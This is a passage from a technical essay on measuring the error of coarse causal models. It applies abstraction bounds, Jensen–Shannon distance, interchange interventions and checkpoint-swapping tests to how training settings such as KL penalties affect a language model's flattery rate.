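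Beckers and colleagues contrast their approach with the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which two models differ on the effect of one on the other. An error of 0.002 adds as much to this count as an error of 0.5, so the count helps little in deciding whether a coarse model is good enough.

### The part of the error that no equation can remove

A coarse model can fail because its equation is wrong or because its variable is wrong. A simple bound separates the two. Suppose that two implementations set a macro-variable to the same value, and that in the same context they lead to the outcomes $y$ and $y'$. The coarse model receives the same input both times, so it makes a single prediction $c$. By the triangle inequality,

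$$d(y,y') \;\le\; d(y,c) + d(c,y') \;\le\; 2\max\{d(y,c),\, d(c,y')\}.$$

The worst-case error is therefore at least half the distance between $y$ and $y'$, whatever equation the coarse model contains. In the cholesterol example, one diet leaves a 10% risk of heart disease and the other an 80% risk. The best single forecast for "medium total" is 45%, which is off by 35 percentage points for both diets, and any other forecast is off by more for at least one of them.

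One of the proofs in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* contains the zero-error case of this half-spread bound, in which all implementations must agree, but the paper does not state the general bound. Chalupka and colleagues' criterion for macro-variables also amounts to a spread of zero.

When the outcome is a single number, predicting the midpoint between the two most extreme outcomes keeps the worst error to half the spread, which is the lower bound. Any error beyond that comes from the equation, and refitting the equation can remove it. When the outcome consists of several numbers, there may be no such midpoint, so even the best prediction can miss by more than half the spread. It never misses by more than the full spread, because the coarse model could always predict one of the outcomes that actually occur.

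The spread depends on which interventions people allow, and without limits it may be infinite. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that one can achieve the same change in an average by raising one component a lot and lowering another to compensate. In the linear example, a point of Python raises a behaviour score by 2 and a point of C lowers it by 2. Adding $1+c$ points of Python and removing $c$ points of C always raises the code share by one point, but changes the score by $2 + 4c$. If $c$ can be anything from 0 to 5, the effect ranges from 2 to 22, so any single prediction will be off by at least 10 at one end. Janzing and Garrido Mejia suspect that many everyday macro-variables depend so strongly on the implementation that no consistency condition, however weak, would hold for them. With an error measure, we can at least quantify this dependence for each variable and list of interventions.

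A spread of zero is necessary but not sufficient for an exact coarse model. Beckers and colleagues construct a chain in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and $X_2$ causes $X_3$, then merge $X_1$ and $X_3$ into one macro-variable. The merged variable is both a cause and an effect of $X_2$, which a causal model without loops can't express. A coarse model of training could have this problem if it included both the average reward over a whole run and the KL distance at the halfway point, because early rewards affect that distance, which affects later rewards.

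There is also a version of the bound for averages. If people use one implementation with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the average miss is at least

$$\min(p,\, 1-p)\; d(y,y').$$

When one implementation is rare, the coarse model can achieve a small error by predicting the outcome of the common implementation and ignoring the rare one.

### Worst case and average on the parabola

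On the parabola with curvature 1, ten steps leave 0.349 of the original error at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.904 at a learning rate of 0.01. These outcomes differ by 0.556, so no equation that uses only the number of steps $T$ can have a worst-case error below 0.278. To reach that bound, a coarse model must predict 0.627 for ten steps, which is badly wrong for both learning rates.

Suppose now that 90% of runs use the learning rate of 0.1. A coarse model that predicts 0.349 has an average miss of 0.056, the lowest possible, but its worst miss is 0.556, twice the lowest possible worst miss. Whether $T$ is an acceptable variable here depends on what happens to the other 10% of runs. If a developer uses the forecast to decide when to stop a run, those runs will stop with 90% of the error remaining.

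The product $\eta T$ does much better. When $\eta T = 1$, the natural equation $e^{-\eta T}$ predicts 0.368. The table compares this prediction with 0.308, the midpoint between the outcomes at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.5.

| Prediction | Miss at $\eta = 0.01$ | Miss at $\eta = 0.1$ | Miss at $\eta = 0.5$ | Worst case | Mean, equal use | Mean, 90/9/1% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
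| 0.308 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.056 |

With these three learning rates, the worst-case error is 0.118, of which 0.058 comes from the variable and the rest from the equation. If we also allow ten steps at a learning rate of 0.5, which leaves almost no error, the lower bound for $T$ alone rises from 0.278 to 0.452.

Refitting halves the worst-case error but raises the average error, slightly when the learning rates are equally common and more than tenfold when 90% of runs use the smallest one. If we instead count the runs whose error reaches a threshold, which prediction does better depends on the threshold. When the learning rates are split 90/9/1%, the natural equation is off by 0.1 or more in 1% of runs, and the midpoint never is. At a threshold of 0.05, the figure is still 1% for the natural equation but rises to 91% for the midpoint.

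### Should the distance depend on the task?

Every number so far depends on $d$, which researchers choose to suit their purpose. Rischel and Weichwald object to this choice for two reasons. First, researchers often compare candidate sets of coarse variables, and to define a distance on each set they must decide how important its variables are when they have only just invented them. Second, anyone who knows the task well enough to choose a good distance could instead judge the coarse model directly by the actions it recommends. If the task is unknown, the measure should favour models that resemble the detailed one in general.

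Their own measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

with logarithms to base 2. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game that gives it a practical meaning. One player names an intervention, then flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or to draw a result from the model. The other player sees the result and states a probability that it is real. With a suitable scoring rule, the second player's best expected score equals the divergence. The square root of the divergence is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. The error of a coarse model is the largest such distance over all its interventions.

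The Jensen–Shannon distance has an advantage over a plain difference for rare behaviours. Suppose one change in training raises the share of dangerous answers from 0.1% to 1%, and another raises it from 50% to 50.9%. The plain difference is 0.9 percentage points in both cases. If the outcome is whether a single answer is dangerous, the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.056 for the first change and 0.008 for the second, which fits the intuition that a tenfold increase matters more.

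The Jensen–Shannon distance can behave badly with numerical outcomes because it ignores how close two values are. On the parabola, the predicted value is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368, and the actual value after a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 is 0.366, both with certainty. These distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Rounding outcomes to one decimal place reduces the distance to 0, since both values become 0.4. But the 0.349 left at a learning rate of 0.1 rounds to 0.3, so its distance from the prediction remains 1. The researcher therefore has to judge which differences matter when choosing the bins.

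The first objection also seems weaker for training than for science in general. A team usually fixes the outcome, such as a flattery rate on a given test, before it compares possible causes. It can then define $d$ on the outcome alone and use the same $d$ for the penalty coefficient, the KL distance and the number of steps. The second objection is stronger when a laboratory publishes a coarse model for others to use, because the laboratory can't foresee their decisions. When the behaviour score is numerical and the purpose is known, a difference in the score's own units is easier to interpret, and a Jensen–Shannon distance is a sensible addition if the behaviour is rare.

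### Errors of successive simplifications

People often simplify in stages. A laboratory might first replace the training program with a model that contains $\beta$, the number of steps, the KL distance and the flattery rate, and later drop everything except $\beta$ and the flattery rate. If the errors of the two stages put an upper limit on the total error, the laboratory could check the second simplification against the first coarse model without new training runs.

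The KL divergence gives no such limit. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners with 100 settings each affect a temperature that ranges from 1 to 100. With both at setting 100, the full model assigns temperature $n$ a probability proportional to $1/n^2$. They simplify the model in two steps, removing the influence of one air conditioner and then that of the other. For the intervention that sets both to 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, which add up to 0.61, but the divergence between the full model and the final one is 1.52.

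This happens because the KL divergence averages a log ratio under the starting distribution. The final model hardly ever predicts a temperature above 1. The intermediate model predicts it 17% of the time, so this omission adds little to the error in the second comparison. The full model predicts it 39% of the time, so the same omission adds a lot. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can combine to produce an arbitrarily large error.

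With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42. Two properties of the distance guarantee that the combined error never exceeds the sum. The first is that applying the same processing to two distributions can't move them further apart, because processing can't add information about which of them a result came from. Replacing the full model with the intermediate one inside the longer chain of translations therefore adds at most the first step's error. Replacing the intermediate model with the final one adds at most the second step's error. The other property is the triangle inequality, which limits the combined error to the sum of these two.

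Distances chosen for a task also obey the triangle inequality, but they may lack the other property. Suppose a team measures flattery as a rate but reports only whether a model passes a 5% limit. Rates of 4.9% and 5.1% are almost identical, yet they become a pass and a fail. Rischel and Weichwald note that errors still add up if no translation moves two states further apart, but translating these rates into a pass or fail violates that condition.

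Beckers and colleagues reach a similar result from the other direction. If a coarse model is within $\alpha$ of an exact one, its error is at most $\alpha$. If we instead replace the detailed model with a similar one before summarising, the bound becomes $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which $\tau$ stretches the distance between corresponding states. For training, this factor could be huge, because two sets of weights may be numerically close but behave differently. A bound on the error in predicted weights would barely constrain the error in predicted flattery.

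### Consistency and loss of information

A low error doesn't make a coarse model useful. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, give the example of a laboratory with a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer. Abstracting it to a small model in which smoking affects a health index produces an error of about 0.385, while abstracting it to a single variable with one possible value produces no error, because that model makes no prediction that could fail. The equivalent for training would be a coarse model that records only that the run finished.

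They therefore distinguish four measures, which differ in whether they start from a detailed or a coarse intervention and whether they compare detailed or coarse results. The training questions in the table are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

| Measure | Intervention | Results compared | Possible question about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Detailed | Coarse | After this particular change to the learning rate, will overall flattery match the forecast? |
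| Interventional information loss | Detailed | Detailed | After the same change, can the forecast replace separate flattery rates for each topic? |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | Coarse | Coarse | If a plan specifies only a KL distance of 0.37, will overall flattery match the forecast? |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | Coarse | Detailed | If a plan specifies only a KL distance of 0.37, will flattery on each topic match the forecast? |

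Zennaro and colleagues map a coarse value back to detailed ones by spreading the probability evenly over all the detailed states that share it. They warn that this may be physically meaningless. It certainly would be for final weights, since probably no training run would reach most of the weight settings at a given KL distance. For the interventions, it is better to use an intervention distribution based on what developers actually do, and the outcomes can be described in moderate detail, such as flattery by topic.

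In their framework, interventional information loss is always at least as large as the other three errors, and interventional consistency is at least as large as the superresolution information loss. The second inequality matters for ambiguous variables. Suppose a team uses two methods to bring runs to a KL distance of 0.37, with half the runs using each method, and the flattery rate ends at 90% with one method and 10% with the other. A coarse model that predicts "90% or 10%, with equal probability" matches the mixture perfectly, so its error is zero when the comparison starts from the coarse intervention. Its Jensen–Shannon distance from either method alone is about 0.56. Rischel and Weichwald's error also mixes the implementations before comparing them with the forecast, so it can also be zero here. Researchers therefore have to compare the forecast with each implementation separately to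 find out whether the KL distance is a sound causal variable.

Minimising different measures can also produce different coarse models. In a simulation by Zennaro and colleagues, the abstraction with the best consistency reproduced the probability of a good or bad health index to within a percentage point. But when they used it to predict car accidents, which are further down the causal chain, it gave smokers a 34% probability of an accident, while the detailed model gave 77%. The abstraction with the lowest information loss gave 68%.

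The choice of interventions and outcomes to include has a similar effect. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) takes the worst case over every pair of disjoint sets of coarse variables, but allows researchers to include only the relevant pairs. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss* shows why this can help. An abstraction that had to do well on a broad set of interventions was off by 22 to 28 percentage points on the lung cancer probabilities of interest, compared with 12 to 18 for one fitted to a narrower set. A team that only wants to know how $\beta$ affects flattery should probably leave other effects out of its error.

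### Observed, interventional and counterfactual errors

The two models can also agree on some kinds of question but not others. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines the abstraction error relative to a level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, whose three levels cover what one observes, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened if one had acted differently. The paper's analysis leaves out the third, counterfactual level.

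An observational error compares the coarse model with runs as they occurred, for example in a company's archive. It can be zero even when the interventional error is large. In the cholesterol example, a model that predicts a 61% risk for people with a medium total agrees with the observed population, but its predictions for the two diets are off by 51 and 19 percentage points.

Interventional and counterfactual errors treat the exogenous variables differently. Méloux and colleagues obtain a counterfactual error by giving both models the same exogenous values and comparing the outcomes. Averaging over these values first and then comparing the two distributions gives an interventional error. Beckers and colleagues' measures are counterfactual because they compare outcomes context by context, with the same pairing of contexts for all interventions. The definition of abstraction in *Comparing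 Causal Frameworks* (2023) is also counterfactual, since it requires the state map to turn the detailed model's counterfactual distribution into the coarse model's.

The earlier coin-flip model of flattery, which ignores $\beta$, has no interventional error for randomly chosen base models, but its counterfactual error is large. Each base model flatters under only one of the two penalties, while the coin-flip model gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong under exactly one. The shares of base models it gets wrong under the two penalties therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

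A developer choosing $\beta$ for future runs from the same pool needs only a low interventional error. Someone investigating why a particular model flatters its users, and whether a stronger penalty would have prevented it, needs a low counterfactual error. Counterfactual questions are easier to test in training than in medicine, because a developer can rerun a program with the same seed, but a doctor can't give the same patient both diets from the same starting point. However, using the same seed doesn't always keep the context the same. If the intervention changes the batch size, for instance, the program may use the same random numbers to draw different batches, so the two runs differ in more than the intervention.

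## Testing by swapping parts of training runs

Rerunning training with the same seed and a different penalty is a good way to test a claim about the penalty, but not one about the KL distance, because the new penalty also changes much else about the run. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty with the intermediate steps of a neural network's computation, so they record an intermediate value while the network processes one input and paste that value in while the network processes another.

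### Interchange interventions in neural networks

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a network that takes four shapes as input. The network should output "true" if both the first pair and the second pair match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The coarse model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches, and it outputs "true" when the two variables are equal. The detailed model is the network, whose weights the researchers set by hand so that four of its neurons act as the first-pair variable.

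To check those neurons, a researcher gives the network a source input of square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair doesn't match, and records the values of those four neurons. The researcher then gives it the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, whose first pair does match, and overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. This swap is called an interchange intervention. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should be "true". Both inputs produce "false" on their own, so the network can't pass by answering either one correctly.

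Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = P_{i}\Big(\mathrm{out}\big[\tau(M_{\text{detailed}}(i))\big] = \mathrm{out}\big[M_{\text{coarse}}(\omega(i))\big]\Big),$$

where the swap $i$ comes from a distribution that the researcher chooses and "out" keeps only the output variables. There are 81 possible inputs here, which makes 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

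The theory of Geiger and colleagues includes a general measure of approximate abstraction. IIA is the special case where the distance registers only whether the outputs agree, and the errors are averaged over swaps. $1-\mathrm{IIA}$ is therefore the average error, which puts no useful limit on the worst case. With an IIA of 99%, the coarse model can be completely wrong on one swap in a hundred. Even an IIA of 100% covers only the swaps that the distribution can draw and the values that some input produces. The choice of distribution also matters because if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary input–output accuracy.

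An average can also hide a boundary between cases where the coarse model works and cases where it doesn't. Méloux and colleagues tested a transformer that ranks the tokens in a sequence. They compared it with a coarse model that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest. For sequences of ten different tokens, the coarse model would be right about 90% of the time, but this average combines 0% when the first token is the smallest with 100% when it isn't. Researchers can look for such divisions by grouping inputs whose swaps all succeed. The same should work for training runs, for instance with groups based on reward function, though any group found this way needs checking on new runs.

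### Two checkpoints with the same value

Applying the method to training would extend it beyond its established use. In the shapes network, different neurons carry different variables, but in a finished policy the KL distance and the flattery rate depend on the same weights, so copying the weights that produce a KL distance also copies the flattery rate. When variables overlap inside a network, Geiger and colleagues convert the neurons' activity into new coordinates, for example by a rotation, swap one part, and convert the result back. It seems unlikely that any simple change of coordinates would isolate the KL distance in a language model's weights.

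A simpler solution is to measure the cause and the effect at different times. For example, a coarse model could express the flattery rate at step 2,000 as a function of the KL distance at step 1,000 and the settings used afterwards. The cause is then a property of the weights at step 1,000 and the effect is a property of the weights at step 2,000, so a developer can swap the earlier weights without directly setting the later ones.

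The resulting test takes two checkpoints (saved states of a run), $s_A$ and $s_B$, with the same macro-value but different histories. One might have reached a KL distance of 0.37 quickly under a weak penalty, and the other slowly under a strong one. The developer continues both for $k$ steps under the same later training $c$ and measures the gap

$$\Delta_k = d\big(y_k(s_A, c),\; y_k(s_B, c)\big), \qquad \tau(s_A) = \tau(s_B).$$

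The half-spread bound implies that the coarse model's prediction is off by at least $\Delta_k/2$ for at least one of the two outcomes. A single pair with a large gap can therefore refute a coarse model, but finding no gap in one pair supports it only weakly. The gap must also exceed seed noise, so each checkpoint needs several continuations with different seeds.

Méloux and colleagues describe two criteria from neuroscience that apply the same idea to brain states. Behavioural causal consistency is in effect Chalupka and colleagues' criterion for macro-variables, with behaviour as the outcome. Dynamic causal consistency also requires that states with the same label still share a label one time step later. Two checkpoints with the same KL distance could meet the first requirement but not the second. Suppose that after 500 more steps both policies flatter users 20% of the time, but one has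 a KL distance of 0.5 and the other 0.8. The starting KL distance was enough to predict the rate of flattery at that point but not the later KL distance, so a forecast that extends KL distance step by step would go wrong.

If the two checkpoints already have different flattery rates before the continuation begins, a later gap is expected. Comparing checkpoints that match on both KL distance and flattery rate is more informative. If they still diverge during the continuation, these two measures together omit something that affects how the model develops. Exact matches will be rare, so developers need to save checkpoints often and estimate how much of any gap comes from the remaining mismatch.

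### What has to be copied

The weights are only part of a run's state. Most optimisers also keep a memory of earlier gradients, and this can change what happens next. Take the parabola again, with a learning rate of 0.1, but add momentum, so that each step updates a velocity $v$ before the weight:

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v + w, \qquad w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,v.$$

Run A starts at $w = 1$ with no velocity. Run B started at 1.389 and has just reached $w = 1$ after two steps, with a velocity of 2.5. The two runs now have the same weight and loss. Three steps later, run A is at 0.486 and run B is at −0.041, almost at the minimum.

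A partial copy can erase the part of the history that made a difference. If someone copied only run B's weight and reset the velocity to zero, the copy would follow run A's path exactly. The test would then show no gap, wrongly suggesting that the weight is a sufficient summary of the run.

Resetting the optimizer state can also create a gap that has nothing to do with the macro-variable. Language-model training generally uses Adam or a close relative, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. After a full reset, the usual correction for short averages makes this ratio 1 or −1 for practically every weight, so the first update moves those weights by the whole learning rate, even where the gradient is tiny. Updates in the middle of a run are usually smaller because gradients often change sign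 and partly cancel.

Combining one run's weights with another run's optimiser state may be worse. Suppose the stored averages come from gradients of about 0.001 that cancel out, while the pasted weights produce a gradient of 0.1. With the common decay constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the first update is about three times the learning rate, and the following ones are larger. If the policy's behaviour then gets worse, the transplant itself may be the cause.

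The position in the data matters as well. A run that restarts from the top of its dataset repeats examples it would otherwise have moved past. It is safest to give both continuations the same batches, drawn from data that neither checkpoint has seen, because a batch can otherwise be new to one checkpoint and a repetition for the other. Both continuations also need to start at the same point in the learning-rate schedule, or checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000 will continue at different rates.

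In RL fine-tuning, the developer can fix the prompts, reward function and random seed, but different policies will generate different answers to train on. "The same later training" therefore has to mean the same procedure, which is reasonable because the answers a policy generates are part of the effect of its current state.

### Forcing a state to a value

Some researchers instead intervene directly on a training state during a run. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and becomes accurate on new ones only much later. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97. Their macro-variable was spectral entropy, which is close to 1 when the network's internal representations vary evenly in many directions and close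 to 0 when the variation is concentrated in a few. In ten runs, the network generalised after 14,360 steps on average, by which time the entropy had fallen to about 0.61.

To keep the entropy high, they replaced each example's representation at every step with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another example's. Generalisation then took 19,420 steps on average, a delay of 5,060 steps going by the paper's averages, though the paper gives it as 5,020. The delay has a p-value of 0.044, which is weak evidence with ten runs per condition.

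Even a well-established delay would not show that entropy caused it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing may have altered gradient flow, the optimiser's running averages of squared gradients and the attention layer's behaviour, none of which they measured. The mixing also gives the output layer partly wrong information about every example, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. They therefore call their evidence interventional and avoid the word "causal".

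They also ran a version that rescaled the weights so that their overall size followed the same path as in the ordinary runs. Of 30 runs, 28 generalised within 50,000 steps, taking 22,664 steps on average, a delay of 8,304. The researchers take this as stronger evidence that entropy explains the delay, since the size of the weights can't. But this version is also a second way of keeping the entropy high, and its effect appears larger. The difference could be noise, because five repeat runs without any intervention took between 9,200 and 26,500 steps. It could also mean that entropy alone does not determine the delay.

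Two other results are evidence that entropy is not a sufficient summary. The paper reports that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, but all ten mixed runs eventually generalised. A simpler network without attention, trained on a smaller version of the task, reached an entropy of 0.15 but still failed on new examples after 80,000 steps.

Swapping checkpoints would be a cleaner test. One could take a checkpoint from a mixed run and one from an ordinary run with the same entropy, switch off the mixing, and train both in the same way. If entropy is what matters, both should need about the same number of further steps. The mixing may have left traces in the weights and the optimiser, and the test is meant to show whether they matter.

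### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark to test which measures distinguish valid coarse models from invalid ones. Its ten systems are a gas of particles, a population of predators and prey, heat flow in one and in two dimensions, a magnet, the token-ranking transformer, a gene network from fruit-fly embryos, a two-bit adder, a transistor circuit and the 6502 microprocessor. Each comes with a coarse model that experts accept and with deliberately broken versions. For example, the ideal gas law is valid for a thin gas, and one broken case applies it to a gas that is too dense.

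Some of the more than thirty measures check whether the two models produce similar data in normal operation. Others compare how outputs respond to inputs, what information internal states carry, or what effects interventions have. A good measure had to give a valid model an error of at most 0.10 and an invalid one an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid from invalid models.

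Six controlled experiments then tested for subtler failures, which either can't be seen in normal operation or appear only under particular interventions. The table compares IIA with the researchers' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), run with and without a faithfulness test that disturbs variables the coarse model leaves out.

| Flaw in the coarse model | IIA | CAE without faithfulness test | CAE |
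|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits two variables that can switch the output on by a second route | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value, which a later equation corrects | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a side effect of the input as a cause of the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
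| Uses a wrong threshold that matters only for a value no normal input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Ignores the effect of an intermediate variable on the output | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In the notation used above for the miss $e(u,i)$ of a coarse model in context $u$ under intervention $i$, the CAE has two versions:

$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{E}_{i \mid j}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\,[e(u,i)], \qquad \mathrm{CAE}_{\uparrow} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\,[e(u,i)].$$

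The top-down version, $\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow}$, first draws a coarse intervention $j$ and then one of its implementations $i$. In the benchmark, this meant choosing uniformly at random how many coarse variables to set, which ones and to what values, then drawing a detailed state that fits those values. The bottom-up version, $\mathrm{CAE}_{\uparrow}$, draws a detailed intervention and then identifies the coarse one it implements. If the sampling covers the same interventions, both versions are zero for the same models, but they can differ otherwise. The general definition also allows combining the misses in other ways, such as taking the largest, but the researchers used the average throughout.

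In training, top-down sampling suits settings such as $\beta$, because a developer can draw a value and then draw one of the programs that implement it. Bottom-up sampling is more practical for the KL distance, because a developer can't directly draw a set of weights at a chosen distance, such as 0.37. The developer instead varies the configuration, runs the program and groups the runs by the distance they reach. Some distances may then have only one or a few implementations, and an average over such runs reveals little about ambiguity.

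The faithfulness test also intervenes on the omitted variables. The coarse model predicts that these interventions change nothing, so any change in the summarised result counts as an error. In the second experiment, the output switches on if exactly one of two omitted variables is on, so a test that always changed both together would miss the flaw. Similarly, suppose a coarse model of training contains only the number of RL steps and the flattery rate. Doubling both the rewards and the penalty coefficient leaves the trade-off between reward and drift unchanged, but doubling only one of them shifts it. A test therefore has to change omitted settings separately as well as together.

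How strongly to disturb a training run is a matter of judgement. In the experiment with the unreachable value, the faithfulness test made it harder to separate the valid model from the invalid one, because the disturbances sometimes pushed the system into states it never normally visits. Adding heavy random noise to a policy's weights would do the same and ruin any coarse model's predictions. It is more sensible to change the batch order, the software version or the learning rate within the range that a team uses. If the coarse model fails under an intervention that isn't on the allowed list, such as an excluded learning rate, that failure doesn't refute it.

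### How much the benchmark proves

The benchmark's result for IIA needs careful interpretation. In the third experiment, the real system doubles its input, the coarse model triples it, and a later equation compensates. Swapping an intermediate value between runs can't reveal this difference, because Geiger and colleagues' method matches detailed values to coarse ones by the input that produced them. For an input of 5, 10 in the real system and 15 in the coarse model count as the same value. The difference is like recording a KL distance in bits instead of nats and adjusting the next equation, which does no harm unless someone uses the intermediate number itself.

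Two other results are harder to explain. The benchmark reports that IIA detects the fifth flaw and misses the sixth, but Geiger and colleagues' definition implies the opposite. Under that definition, swaps use only values that some input produces, so IIA should miss the fifth flaw. It should detect the sixth, since pasting in a new intermediate value changes the real output but not the predicted one. The benchmark's implementation of IIA probably departs from the definition. A strict version would still detect two of the six flaws, but not the same two.

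The evidence for faithfulness tests is also narrower than the ten systems suggest. In most of them, the coarse model leaves out no variable that the test could disturb, so the CAE gives the same result with and without the test. Méloux and colleagues name the adder and the gene network as exceptions, but they describe the adder as having no such variables either. The evidence for the test therefore comes mainly from the first two controlled experiments, which the researchers designed to show that it is needed.

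All the coarse models in the benchmark are deterministic, whereas a coarse model of training will usually predict a distribution over outcomes. The interventional form of the CAE can handle such models, but Méloux and colleagues leave the counterfactual form for them to future work. The benchmark contains no training runs, so its results support the CAE as a general tool but don't show how well it works on runs that take days. Around 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems, but that many would take far more compute on a language model than on an adder.

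### Maps that are too flexible

Every test in this section takes the state map $\tau$ as given. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, passing a causal abstraction test provides little evidence, because some map will make almost any coarse model pass. Méloux and colleagues accept that this limits the CAE too.

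Suppose a team believes that "effective drift" causes flattery and has an equation relating the two. It then defines a policy's effective drift as whatever value makes the equation give the policy's measured flattery rate. The coarse model now fits every finished run perfectly, because the map from policies to drift values already uses the flattery rate. Testing it on new runs wouldn't reveal the problem, since their drift would be calculated from their flattery rates too. A neural network trained to read "drift" off the weights could learn the same kind of map without anyone intending it.

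Méloux and colleagues list three partial safeguards: assigning each detailed variable to only one coarse variable, testing the omitted variables, and intervening on several variables at once. For training states, the time gap in the checkpoint test also helps. If a map actually measures flattery at step 1,000, it must still predict flattery at step 2,000 under new settings. If it succeeds, the team has learned that current flattery predicts later flattery well.

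The objection is much weaker for a setting such as $\beta$, because the configuration file fixes its value before the run begins, leaving nothing to fit. A KL distance is an intermediate case. Its formula is fixed, but someone has to choose the prompts used to measure it and could try several sets until one gives a good result. The share of code in a data mixture depends on a rule for what counts as code, which could be adjusted in a similar way. Developers can prevent this by fixing the prompts and the rule before they look at any model's behaviour.

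## Estimating the error from a limited number of runs

After fixing its state map, a team has to decide which runs to train. Results can vary with the implementation and the random seed, so the natural design has three levels: a few macro-values, several implementations of each value, and several seeds per implementation. The statistical methods are standard, but their use for training variables is an inference.

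### Choosing the runs

To test whether the KL distance has a determinate effect on flattery, a team might choose distances of 0.2, 0.37 and 0.6. It needs at least three because a straight line fits any two points, so two distances couldn't show that a linear equation was wrong. For each distance, the team trains some runs with a weaker penalty, some for more steps, some with a higher learning rate and some with a different reward function. It saves checkpoints often enough to get one near the target distance from each run. The team should also report runs that collapse or never reach the target, since leaving them out could make the implementations look more alike than they are.

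A sweep, which varies one setting inside one program, can't replace this design because it implements each distance in only one way. If the team reaches all three distances by changing only $\beta$, it can draw a smooth curve of flattery against KL distance with small error bars, but a curve of flattery against $\beta$ would fit just as well. The fitted equation would also include the effects of any peculiarity of the program or of this way of reaching the distance. More seeds would narrow the error bars without showing whether a longer run at the same distance would fall on the curve.

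### Separating the sources of error

At one macro-value, we can write the result of a run with implementation $k$ and seed $s$ as

$$y_{ks} = c + b + a_k + \varepsilon_{ks}.$$

Here $c$ is the coarse model's prediction, $b$ is the gap between that prediction and the average over implementations, $a_k$ is implementation $k$'s deviation from that average, and $\varepsilon_{ks}$ is seed noise. Refitting the coarse model can remove only $b$. For a new run with a randomly chosen implementation, the expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of $a_k$ and $\varepsilon_{ks}$.

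Take invented results for a KL distance of 0.37. Four implementations with five seeds each have mean flattery rates of 0.50, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.47, and runs of the same implementation have a standard deviation of 0.03. The overall mean is 0.53, and the variance of the four means is

$$\frac{(-0.03)^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.08^2 + (-0.06)^2}{3} \approx 0.00367.$$

Seed noise contributes $0.03^2/5 = 0.00018$ to this figure, because an average of five runs still varies by chance. Subtracting it leaves 0.00349, so the standard deviation between implementations is about 0.059, twice the seed noise.

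If the coarse model predicts 0.58, then $b$ is −0.05 and the expected squared miss is about $0.0025 + 0.0035 + 0.0009 = 0.0069$, or a typical miss of 0.083. Half of the squared miss comes from the choice of variable. The estimate of $b$ is uncertain, because four implementations determine their average only to within a standard error of 0.030, so the gap of 0.05 could be chance. The half-spread bound covers the worst case. The means range from 0.47 to 0.61, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.07 for one of them, with a small allowance for seed noise.

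If the four implementations are like random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.059 runs from about 0.03 to 0.23. More seeds would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having tried only four implementations. Using the same 20 runs to test ten implementations with two seeds each would reduce the standard error of the average from 0.030 to 0.020. Testing twenty implementations with one seed each would reduce it further, but the team would then need to know the size of the seed noise already to separate it from implementation differences.

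The subtraction can also give a negative number if seed noise is large. With a seed standard deviation of 0.15, seed noise would contribute 0.0045 to the variance of the means, more than the 0.00367 observed. People usually report such an estimate as zero, but it would mean that this experiment was too noisy to detect a difference. The implementations could still differ considerably.

Holding out implementations gives a more direct check. If the team predicts each implementation's rate from the average of the other three, the predictions are off by 0.04, 0.013, 0.107 and 0.08, or 0.06 on average. Using the average of all four would lower this error to 0.045, but only because the average would then include the rate being predicted. Holding out seeds would be far more misleading, because the other four runs of the same implementation predict the fifth to within about 0.03, however much the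 implementations differ.

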